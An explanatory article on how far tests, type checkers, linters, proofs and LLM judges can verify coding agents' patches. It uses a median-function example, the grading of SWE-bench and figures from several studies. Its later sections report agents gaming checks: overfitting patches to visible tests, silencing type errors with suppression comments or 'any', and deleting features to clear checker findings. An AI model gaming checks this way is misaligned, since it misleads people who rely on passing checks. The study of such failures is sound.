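# How far tests, type checkers and proofs can verify the work of AI agents

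## What can a machine check, and what is left to people?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it search a codebase, edit files and run commands. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, often the text of an *issue* (a bug report or feature request filed with a software project), and the agent returns a *patch*, a proposed set of changes to the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the work into reading the issue, exploring the code, locating the bug, implementing a fix and verifying it. In practice the agent repeats the last two steps. It edits a file and runs the tests, the error messages go back into the model's input, and it edits again until the tests pass or its budget runs out. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a toolkit, SWE-Agent, whose file editor also has a built-in checker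 for suspicious code.

Suppose the tests take ten seconds and a careful reading of the patch takes a programmer an hour. In that hour the machine can test 360 versions. A person can't review each version at that speed, so the agent relies on an *automated check* to guide its revisions. An automated check is any procedure that a machine runs on a piece of work and that returns accept or reject without human judgment. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that test feedback in these workflows is part of the mechanism that selects the patch. If an agent revises a patch until it passes ten tests, those passes are weaker evidence that the patch is correct than passes on *held-out tests*, which the agent cannot see while it works.

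### The kinds of check

A small example will serve for all of them. A programmer asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length that is the middle entry after sorting; for a list of even length the usual convention takes the mean of the two middle entries. The agent returns this Python function, with three tests:

```python
def median(xs: list[float]) -> float:
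    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]

assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([10, -5, 0, 4, 4]) == 4
```

All three tests pass. The function is wrong all the same: for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, and the median is 2.5.

A *compiler* translates source code into a form that a machine can execute, and rejects code that breaks the grammar of the language. It would have rejected this function if a colon were missing. A *type checker* compares the kinds of value that a program declares with how it uses them. If the agent had written `len(s) / 2` with a single slash, the result would be a fractional number, which cannot be a position in a list, and the type checker would reject the line without running it. But the actual fault passes, because 3 and 2.5 are both numbers. A *linter* searches for patterns that often accompany mistakes. If the agent had sorted the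 list into `s` and then picked its answer from the unsorted `xs`, a linter would report that `s` is never used, but it finds nothing to report in the actual function.

A *unit test* runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. The three tests above execute every line of the function but don't reveal the fault, because all three lists have odd length. A test on a list of even length might not reveal it either. For example, the function correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 2, 3] because the two middle entries are equal.

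A *regression test* is one that passed before a change and should still pass after it. A project's regression suite is its accumulated set of these tests. Many projects run the suite, along with builds and linters, on every proposed change, which is called continuous integration (CI). If the agent had sorted the caller's own list in place, the medians would be the same, but a chart elsewhere in the program that relied on the readings being in date order would now show them jumbled, and only a test of the chart would reveal the error.

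*Differential testing* means running the function and a second program that does the same job on the same inputs, then inspecting every difference in their outputs. The second program might be an older version or a slow, simple one. Python's standard library has a median function, and comparing the function with it on a thousand random lists would expose the fault almost at once. A *formal proof* is a machine-checkable mathematical argument that a program meets a formally stated specification on every input.

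The costs in the table are rough ones for ordinary projects.

| Check | What it rules out | Cost to write | Cost to run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Text that breaks the grammar of the language | Nothing beyond the program | Seconds to minutes | Well-formed programs that compute the wrong thing |
| Type checker | Operations on the wrong kind of value | A few words of annotation per function | Seconds | A wrong value of the right type, such as 3 for 2.5 |
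| Linter | Patterns on its list, such as unused variables | Nothing, once the project has its rules | Seconds | Faults that match no pattern |
| Unit test | Wrong output on the inputs in the test | Minutes, plus knowledge of the right answer | Usually under a second | Every other input |
| Regression suite | Loss of behaviour that existing tests cover | Years of accumulated tests, little for any one change | Minutes to hours | New behaviour, and old faults that the tests treat as normal |
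| Comparison with a reference program | Differences from the reference on the inputs tried | A second program, unless one exists | The running time of both programs, per input | Faults that both programs share |
| Formal proof | Any departure from the formal specification | A specification in logic and a proof, often longer than the program | Seconds to hours | Mistakes and omissions in the specification |

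### The oracle problem

Every check in the table from the unit test down depends on an *oracle*, a source for the right output. For the median of three numbers, anyone who can count can be the oracle. But suppose an analyst asks an agent to compute last year's revenue from a million raw sales records. The query runs in a second, but it is much harder to know whether the figure is right, because the analyst would not have needed the query if anyone had known the answer. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker called programs of this sort, which were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", non-testable.

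Testers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*. The main survey of it, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 take the right answer from a formal specification, and only 56 deal with the case where no automated oracle exists. This emphasis doesn't match practice in industry, where, according to the survey, most testers have no formal specification to work from.

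Testers can derive an oracle, a way to tell whether a result is correct, from something else. Regression tests use the previous version of the program, on the assumption that it was right about everything the change was not supposed to touch. A reference program supplies expected results on demand, though somebody still has to trust it. Detecting a crash requires hardly any oracle, because a crash is nearly always an error. For example, the median function crashes on an empty list, and a tool that feeds it random inputs will find the crash without any definition of a median.

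Barr and colleagues describe a cleverer device, the metamorphic relation, which must hold between several runs of the same program. For example, if every number in a list changes sign, the median must change sign too. The faulty function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], which reveals a fault without anyone having to supply the right answer for either list. But the tester has to choose a relation that the fault violates. Shuffling the list should leave the median unchanged, and adding 10 to every entry should raise it by 10, but the faulty function satisfies both relations. Barr and colleagues say the biggest challenge for the method is discovering such relations automatically.

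When these methods can't determine whether the output is correct, a person has to judge it. Barr and colleagues divide the human effort into writing oracles and evaluating what the tests produce, and both take real work. They cite an experiment with a tool that watches a program run and guesses its general properties. When people sorted the guesses into right and wrong, they marked half of the wrong ones as right. This is only one experiment on a few Java programs, but it is evidence against treating human judgments as correct by definition.

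The survey also defines terms for the ways an oracle can fail. Let *a* be a run of the program, D the oracle in use, and G the *ground truth*, an oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody has G outside trivial cases. D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is right. It is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle can produce a *false acceptance*, passing work that is wrong, and an incomplete one can produce a *false rejection*, failing work that is correct. For example, a test that requires the exact words "list is empty" in an error message will reject a correct function whose message reads "no data".

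Here *a* is a single run. Each of the three tests of the median function is sound in this sense, because 2 is the median of [3, 1, 2]. The false acceptance occurs when someone concludes from three correct runs that the function is correct.

### Where a pass and a good program come apart

The inference can also fail at two earlier points. A person with an intent writes a specification (the statement of what the work must do), somebody turns the specification into a check, and the check runs on some inputs. Something can get lost at each of these steps.

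A specification may not match what the programmer intended. Here the programmer asked for "the median". Python's standard library has a function, `median_high`, that deliberately returns the larger of the two middle entries, for people who want an answer that occurs in their data. The agent's function is correct by that specification on lists of even length. Whether 3 or 2.5 is right for [1, 2, 3, 4] depends on what the programmer wanted the number for, which more testing cannot determine.

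A check may not match the specification. Suppose the specification defines the median of an even-length list as the mean of the two middle entries, but an agent's function returns the larger of the two. If the agent writes a test by running the function and copying down the output, it will produce `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`, which treats the wrong answer as the expected one. A check can also be consistent with the specification but too weak. The median must lie between the smallest and largest entries, but the faulty function would pass a test for that on every one of a million random lists. A proof can have the same problem, because someone must first put the specification into logic. One textbook definition counts *m* as a median if at least half of the entries are no larger than *m* and at least half are no smaller. The faulty function satisfies this definition for every non-empty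 list, so a proof of that would be valid even though the function returns 3 where the programmer wanted 2.5.

Tests check only the inputs that someone tries, and there are more than 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit integers. A good tester chooses inputs carefully (an even length, repeated entries, an empty list) but can still try only a sample. A proof has the advantage here because it covers every input that its specification covers.

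Research on program repair calls a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests that an evaluation ran on it, whether or not it is correct. A *correct* patch does what its requester intended, including on inputs that no test covers. The median function is plausible but incorrect. A correct patch can also differ from the one a human wrote. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developers' own, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

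### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Benchmarks for coding agents apply these checks on a large scale, and *SWE-bench* set the pattern. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 *pull requests*, which are changes proposed for review and merging, in twelve popular Python projects. They kept a change only if it resolved an issue, changed the test files and had been merged by the project's *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes in. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the human solution had introduced, since an agent could not guess the names. That left 2,294 tasks.

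The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the human change, but not the tests. To grade its patch, a script restores that earlier codebase, installs it, adds the test files from the human pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs those files. Two lists of tests decide the outcome. The *reproduction tests* (SWE-bench's own term is "fail-to-pass") fail on the faulty code and pass with the *reference patch*, the human change that the maintainers merged. The regression tests ("pass-to-pass") pass both with and without it. The typical task has one reproduction test and 51 regression tests. It counts as resolved only if all of them pass, with no partial credit, and a missing test counts as a failure.

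Passing SWE-bench's tests shows only that a patch is plausible, not that it is correct. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) overstates the case when it says that if the reproduction tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". Suppose the issue reads "median of [1, 2, 3, 4] comes out as 3" and the only reproduction test checks that the result for that list is 2.5. A patch that averages the two middle entries only for lists of length four will pass without fixing other even-length lists. Brand and Denain note that the regression tests are also limited to those in files that the human pull request touched, so a patch may introduce a bug that the project's other tests would have caught.

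SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks with the same pass rule. OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 of the original tasks for two problems: issue texts too vague to work from, and reproduction tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated the severity of both problems in each task from 0 to 3, and the task was removed if any of them gave either problem a 2 or a 3. The name "Verified" can mislead, because both ratings address only the risk of wrongly failing an agent. Developers could report tests weak enough to pass a wrong patch only in a free-form field for other major problems.

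*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces a separate, harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 are public, 858 are held back to test for overfitting later, and 276 come from the private code of startups. It leaves out trivial edits, and the average reference patch runs to 107 lines across four files. Grading again uses reproduction and regression tests, after human reviewers removed those that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. The larger change is that each task comes with a list of requirements and, where it matters, the names of the classes and functions that the tests call. The requirements are based on the tests themselves, so the gap between specification and check is much narrower than for an ordinary issue. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be under-specified, and that the benchmark might also be worth studying without its requirements.

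## How much confidence does a passing check deserve?

The answer depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of an agent's attempts at a task that are correct. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong attempts that the check passes, and *b* the false rejection rate, the share of correct attempts that it fails. (Earlier *a* was a single run of a program. From here on it is a rate.)

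Take a check with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, round numbers chosen for illustration, and 1,000 attempts at a task that the agent gets right 60% of the time. Of the 600 correct attempts 570 pass, and of the 400 wrong ones 80 pass. So 570 of the 650 passing attempts are correct, which is 87.7%. In general, the probability that passing work is correct is

*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

On a harder task, *p* might be 0.1. Of 1,000 attempts, 95 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones would pass, so only 34.5% of the passing attempts would be correct. The check has the same error rates as before, but a patch that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. A team that learned to trust its tests on routine bug fixes will trust them too much when the agent takes on harder work.

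The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − *b*)/*a*, here 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4.75 to 9, or 34.5%. Eliminating false rejections would raise the factor only from 4.75 to 5, but halving *a* would double it, raising the probability that passing work is correct from 34.5% to 51.4%. For that probability to reach 95%, *a* can be as high as 7.5% when *p* is 0.6, but must be below 0.6% when *p* is 0.1.

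### Adding a second check

Passing a second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, raising the 34.5% to about 71.5%. This holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong patch that passed one check is no more likely than any other wrong patch to pass the other, and likewise for correct patches.

Checks that share a misunderstanding violate this condition. An agent that takes "median" to mean the larger of the two middle entries will write both its function and its test that way, and a second model reviewing the work may read the request the same way. Wu and colleagues note that a newly generated test can cover more behaviour and still share the interpretation that produced the broken patch. Suppose half of the wrong patches that passed the first check rest on a misreading built into the second, so they are certain to pass it, and the other half pass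 at the usual 20%. The second check then accepts 60% of the wrong patches that reach it. Passing it multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 1.6, which raises the probability from 34.5% to only 45.5%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One judge picked at random accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers and 95.5% of correct ones, so (1 − *b*)/*a* fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the system submitted a correct answer up to 4.8 percentage points more often. Extra opinions help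 only where the judges make different mistakes, and finding out whether they do requires a sample of work whose correctness is already known.

### Retrying until something passes

Since attempts take little effort, people can discard each patch that fails and ask for another until one passes. Suppose half the tasks are easy (*p* = 0.8) and half are hard (*p* = 0.02), with the same check as before.

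| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct patch accepted | Tasks with a wrong patch accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted | Chance that a patch accepted on the last allowed attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 12% | 49% | 77% |
| 2 | 47% | 20% | 33% | 51% |
| 3 | 49% | 26% | 25% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 52% | 48% | 0% | Falls towards 9% |

Retries add 13 correct patches and 36 wrong ones per 100 tasks. Most of the easy tasks are finished after an attempt or two, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where wrong patches that pass outnumber correct ones by about ten to one. If a wrong patch does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after one attempt, and if it does more than 3.3 times as much, it is best to make no attempt at all.

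Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let *s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* be the chance that one attempt passes. The probability of ending up with a correct patch within *N* attempts is then

[*p*(1 − *b*)/*s*] × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the right-hand factor approaches 1, leaving the probability that passing work is correct. Retrying makes it more likely that some patch passes, but for a given task it doesn't make a passing patch more likely to be correct.

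Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's *passing* attempts, the weak model can't catch up however many times it retries. They tested this on two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, using each collection's original tests to accept solutions and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether those solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often than those from stronger models. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. One wrong solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

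Stroebl and colleagues then drew 200 attempts per exercise, counted a correct accepted solution as +1, and subtracted a penalty between 0 and 8 for accepting a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison. Most exercises were either very easy or very hard, as in the table above. For the Code Llama models, though, the share of wrong solutions rose much more slowly with further attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this.

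The same pattern appears outside language models. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of two older repair programs, SPR and Prophet, in which plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the programs stopped at an early plausible patch, enlarging the search led them to find fewer correct ones. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automated check had accepted, and the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts a problem had needed. The number of attempts before a pass is therefore worth recording.

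### How far the assumptions hold

The table assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that *a* is the same for every task. The results depend heavily on the second assumption. Suppose the tests catch every wrong patch on 80% of tasks and none on the other 20%. The average *a* is still 0.2, and one attempt per task still gives 39% correct and 12% wrong. But unlimited retries now give about 88% correct and 12% wrong, because on most tasks only a correct patch can pass. A hard task takes about fifty attempts, though.

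Real tests seem to lie between these two cases. When Iyengar ran the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competition problems, *a* was zero on most tasks and high on a few. Stroebl and colleagues also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests produced most of their effect, but that subset was large (70 of 150 tasks on HumanEval). Retrying is therefore much safer for a team that knows which of its tests are weak than for one that knows only how weak they are on average.

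The rate also changes with the model, so a rate measured on last year's agent can't be carried over to this year's. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that *a* rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' passing code is wrong more often, because *a* is a share of wrong attempts and their figure is a share of passing ones. If we ignore false rejections, passing work is 88% correct for a weak model with *p* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.015, and 97% correct for a strong one with *p* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.31. The strong model's passing work is more reliable because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

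*b* also varies from task to task. Stroebl and colleagues regarded false rejections as a minor problem, since one can try again, and were unsure whether a check that rejects every correct solution ever arises in practice. Such checks do arise, at least when models write them, and no number of retries will get a correct solution past one. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write checks for agents' tasks, traces 88–96% of each model's false rejections to checks that failed every piece of work on their task, right or wrong.

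Attempts are not fully independent either, because a model may produce nearly the same wrong patch repeatedly. Iyengar's formula leaves out these near-duplicates and may be misleading when *N* is large.

### When the agent has already used the test

So far each attempt has been a fresh one, but a coding agent usually reads the error message and revises its last attempt, which changes how much confidence a later pass deserves. Suppose that 60 of 100 first drafts are correct and all 60 pass the test, along with 8 of the 40 wrong ones. If the agent stopped there, 60 of the 68 passing drafts (88%) would be correct. But it revises the 32 failing drafts until they pass. Say half of these revisions remove the fault and the other half only satisfy the test, like the median patch that works only for lists of length four. All 100 final patches then pass, but only 76 are correct.

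The test raised the number of correct patches from 60 to 76, but every wrong patch that the agent delivers now passes it. For delivered work, *a* has gone from 0.2 to 1 and the factor (1 − *b*)/*a* is 1, so running the same test again adds no evidence. This can happen without the agent trying to cheat. Wu and colleagues cite a study of small programs that found such overfitting in patches by novice human programmers too.

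Held-out tests keep their value as long as the agent doesn't see the tests or their results before the final patch is chosen. If the agent learns that a patch failed and may submit another, it is again retrying against an imperfect check, this time the held-out tests.

### Choosing among several candidates

A system can produce several candidate patches, score each one and submit the one with the highest score, instead of submitting the first that passes. Much of the research on this method assumes an accurate scorer, but *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that one rarely exists in practice.

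A score has an advantage over a fixed pass or fail because one can move the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers *a* from 0.2 to 0.02 but raises *b* from 0.05 to 0.5. The factor (1 − *b*)/*a* rises from 4.75 to 25, and on a task with *p* = 0.1, the probability that passing work is correct rises from 34.5% to 74%. However, the stricter threshold requires about 15 attempts per accepted patch, compared with about 4 for the looser one. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that this trade-off between *a* and *b* across thresholds fully determines the accuracy of both retrying and picking the top-scoring attempt on a given problem. With unlimited attempts, the two methods converge to the same accuracy. The paper also proves that results with a few attempts generally can't predict results with many, so a promising pilot is weak evidence of how well a method will work with a hundred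 times as many attempts.

A strict threshold can do harm when an agent has few attempts. Iyengar examined an agent that resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues on the first attempt. Submitting only patches that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be right lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which chose among fixed thresholds, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, however, submitting the highest-rated patch did better than any of the thresholds.

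Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better scorer in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. A language model asked to grade an attempt assigns a probability to each possible grade. Ordinary judging keeps only the most likely grade, and on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, 27% of comparisons between two attempts ended in a tie. Their method averages the grades on a 20-step scale, weighted by probability, then averages again over three criteria and eight repetitions. In one case, an agent had to speed up a slow database query. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. In the other, the agent never checked its query against the real database. A judge with five grades tied the two attempts in 88 of 100 trials, while the new method preferred the right one in 77 of 100.

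The new method improves results modestly. When GPT-5.5 makes five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, picking one at random succeeds 83.1% of the time, picking with the new method succeeds 86.5%, and a perfect selector would reach 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, the figures are 76.1%, 78.2% and 84.4%. The method thus achieves 38% of the possible improvement over random choice on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where it beats the best single model by only 1.4 points.

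More repetition is unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Averaging reduces random variation but leaves consistent mistakes. Kwok and colleagues saw accuracy in pairwise comparisons rise only from 74.7% to 77.5% when they increased repetitions from one to sixteen. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models ranked 128 of their own answers to each problem. The paper estimates that, as computing effort grows, consistent bias accounts for 91–99% of the remaining ranking error. The rankings become more stable, but some wrong answers still rank above correct ones. The perfect selector's 84.4% on SWE-bench measures plausible patches, which are not necessarily correct.

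## What do compilers, type checkers and linters catch?

Unlike a test, a type check covers every possible input, but only for a narrow class of mistakes.

### What a type checker proves

The checker accepts the faulty median function from earlier without running it or looking at any particular list. It starts from the declaration that `xs` is a list of numbers. Sorting such a list gives another list of numbers, so that is the type of `s`. The length of a list is a whole number, and so is half that length rounded down, which means `len(s) // 2` can be used as a position. The entry at that position is a number, which matches the function's declared return type.

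A type system is *sound* if no program that passes the type checker can misuse a value in the ways the system tracks. The usual proof first shows that running a step of a well-typed program never changes the type of an expression, so a number can't turn into text. It then shows that a well-typed program can always take its next step unless it has finished, so it never reaches an operation that makes no sense for its values, such as dividing a word by 2. Most type systems don't track the length of a list, so the median function can pass the type checker and still crash on an empty list.

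To provide the guarantee, a type checker has to reject some programs that would run without error. For example, it rejects code that adds a number to a word even in a branch that never runs, because no checker can work out for every program which branches will run.

Python and TypeScript (JavaScript with types added) have *gradual* type systems, which let programmers annotate only some of the code. Where TypeScript can't infer a type, it normally assigns `any`, which can be used almost anywhere without a type error. Neither language enforces the annotations while the program runs. If a web service sends the word "unknown" for a value annotated as a number, the program keeps running with that word. Passing a type check in these languages is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the types are right.

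Rust's compiler is stricter: it won't build a program until all the types fit, and it tracks *ownership*. Each value has one owner. Other code can borrow the value, but no code can change it while it is borrowed for reading. These rules prevent a program from using memory it has already released and two threads from changing the same data at once. They would also catch the version of the median function that sorted the caller's list, because a Rust function that borrows a list only for reading can't sort it in place. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked `unsafe`.

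A function from Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, shows what types catch and what they miss. The model DeepSeek Coder 33B had to find the largest divisor of *n* that is smaller than *n*:

```typescript
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
}
```

For *n* = 1 the loop never runs and the function returns nothing. The compiler rejects the function because its first line declares that it returns a number. Adding `return 1` at the end fixes the compile error, but so would `return 7`. If the model had also reversed the comparison in the loop and written `i < 0`, the loop would never run for any positive *n*, and the function would return 1 for 15 instead of 5. The compiler would accept this too, because both comparisons have the same type (true or false), but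 a single test on 15 would reveal the error.

### What share of real faults do types detect?

The best-known measurement of how many bugs type checkers catch predates coding agents. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. They took the code from just before each fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker reported 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. Of the bugs that neither could detect, 55% were general failures to implement the specification. The next largest group was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address.

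The 15% figure probably understates the benefit of types during development, because these bugs had already reached a shared codebase, often after testing and review. The figure depends on thorough annotation and strict settings. TypeScript found 22 of the 60 bugs it caught only because version 2.0 added a strict check for missing values.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Most of the failing programs compiled. By the paper's counts, the compiler rejected 292 of roughly 1,620 failing HumanEval programs (18%) and 248 of roughly 920 failing MBPP programs (27%). On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and the rest were syntax errors, so perfect typing could have removed at most about a fifth of all failures. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) cites the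 94% figure as if it applied to all failures, inviting readers to imagine 94% of theirs going away. These programs were first drafts by models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the share may be different for current agents.

Linters and other static tools have a similar limit. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 defects in changes to ten open-source projects and ran nine free tools, including compilers and linters, with their default settings. Together, the tools detected 8 of the defects. Many of the defects broke project-specific rules, such as a ban on printing to the console from certain code, which a general-purpose tool can't check unless someone configures it to.

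### Ruling out type errors while the model writes

A language model writes code one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In type-constrained generation, a checker examines each token before the model continues. If the token would make it impossible to complete the program without a type error, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws another.

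An ordinary type checker can't check code as a model writes it, because it rejects nearly every half-written program. Mündler and colleagues built one that tracks which variables exist and what type the current position requires, then searches for a way to continue the expression so that it has that type. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. Without the checker, the model closed the bracket, which caused a type error. The search found that `.toString()` turns a number into text, so the checker allowed that continuation, and the model generated it.

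When the models wrote functions from descriptions, compile errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Eliminating every syntax error would have removed only 9% and 5% of them. However, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it went from 79.6% to 81.8%. The gain was 37% when the task was to repair programs that didn't compile. Code that compiles can still be wrong, especially when a weak model wrote it. Of the 21 additional programs that Qwen2.5 32B got to compile, 15 passed their tests; for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, it was about 15 of 99. The median time per function rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

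The experiment's design favoured the method. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and constrained only a second attempt at the others. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same six models did better in nearly every setting without constraints than with them always on. At the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval unconstrained and 72.3% constrained.

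The likely cause is that the checker rejects some valid code. For example, TypeScript allows a function to call a helper that appears later in the file, but this checker doesn't. When a model begins such a call, the checker forces it to continue with text to which it assigns low probability, and the output may degenerate until it reaches the time or token limit. When Biagiola and colleagues constrained only syntax, with a checker that accepted every valid program, correctness rose by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. A team considering this method should first check how much of the language the checker supports.

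### Checker messages as feedback to agents

Most coding agents run the checker after editing a file and read its messages. Wynter measured the effect of such messages on 25 of the altered changes, which contained all 31 defects. Three Claude models worked on each change five times alone, with instructions to review it against the project's conventions. They worked on it another five times with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature.

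| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost per change alone | Cost per change with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Given the checker's findings, the medium model repaired twice as many changes as the large model did alone, at about a fifth of the cost. But the comparison favors the checker. It found all 31 defects, Wynter's company sells it, and the agents working alone mostly had to guess the rules it already had. When the defect was visible in the code, such as callers still using a renamed function's old name, the models alone repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of a checker from the value of writing down a project's rules.

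*CheckerBench* (2026) tested the effect of removing feedback from agents that write new rules for static-analysis tools. In one variant, the agents could request a build or an analysis but never saw the output, and they passed far fewer tasks. On the 43 tasks that they passed both ways, they averaged 45 turns and 61 tool calls with feedback, and 63 turns and 84 tool calls without it. This feedback included the results of running the agent's own work, so it was more informative than compiler messages alone.

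*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Yusuke Endoh, 2026) found that a type checker made the work slower. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simplified version of Git, the version-control program, 20 times in plain Python and 20 times in Python with a strict type checker. The checker raised the average cost from $0.38 to $0.57 and the average number of turns from 13 to 21. Every run passed its tests with or without the checker, so the checker could not improve the success rate, and some of the extra cost came from writing type annotations. Feedback seems to save turns when an agent would otherwise be guessing, but to add turns when the agent would have got the task right anyway.

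*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that the linter in Aider, a coding agent, mattered slightly more when a task took several rounds of requests, because it helped the agent apply its edits reliably. But the linter also introduced new kinds of failure when the agent ran fully automatically.

### Silenced warnings and false alarms

An agent can get code past a type checker without fixing it, just as it can by editing a test. Suppose the checker rejects an agent's median function because it contains `s[len(s) / 2]`. The agent can fix the error by changing `/` to `//`, or hide it by adding the comment `# type: ignore`, which makes the checker skip the line. If the agent only adds the comment, the function crashes every time anyone calls it. In TypeScript, an agent can hide errors with the `any` type, a cast such as `as string` that overrides the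 inferred type, an exclamation mark that declares a value is never missing, or a suppression comment.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by agents with 269 by humans. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and the humans 0.24 times. Agents also used more casts and exclamation marks. But they used more of nearly every advanced type feature, including the safe ones, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did. The counts also don't show how often an `any` was there to silence an error. Humans bypass type checks too. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), which classifies 633 bugs in 16 TypeScript projects, gives bypassing checks with `as any` as an example of a type error.

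A suppression comment can be useful if it draws attention to a problem. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects without changing what the code does. When an agent can't clear an error without changing behaviour, it inserts a suppression comment and, if it suspects a real bug, marks the line for human review. After each edit, a script compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference.

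Agents also clear findings by deleting the code that caused them. In Wynter's experiment, the large model working alone removed a newly added file or otherwise undid the feature in 44 of 125 runs. Counting remaining defects would have scored all 44 as successes. The commercial checker reports deleted files to the agent, and when that report was switched off, the medium model's removals rose from 2 to 29.

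False alarms also waste effort. *Opera* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to make a function accept any string, and the compiler reported two type errors. The agent fixed one, then drifted into searching other files while the compiler kept reporting the other. The remaining error was in code that checked whether a string was in a fixed list. The check runs correctly in JavaScript, but TypeScript rejected it because the list had a narrower type than the string. A second model, acting as a critic, pointed out that the list needed a broader type annotation.

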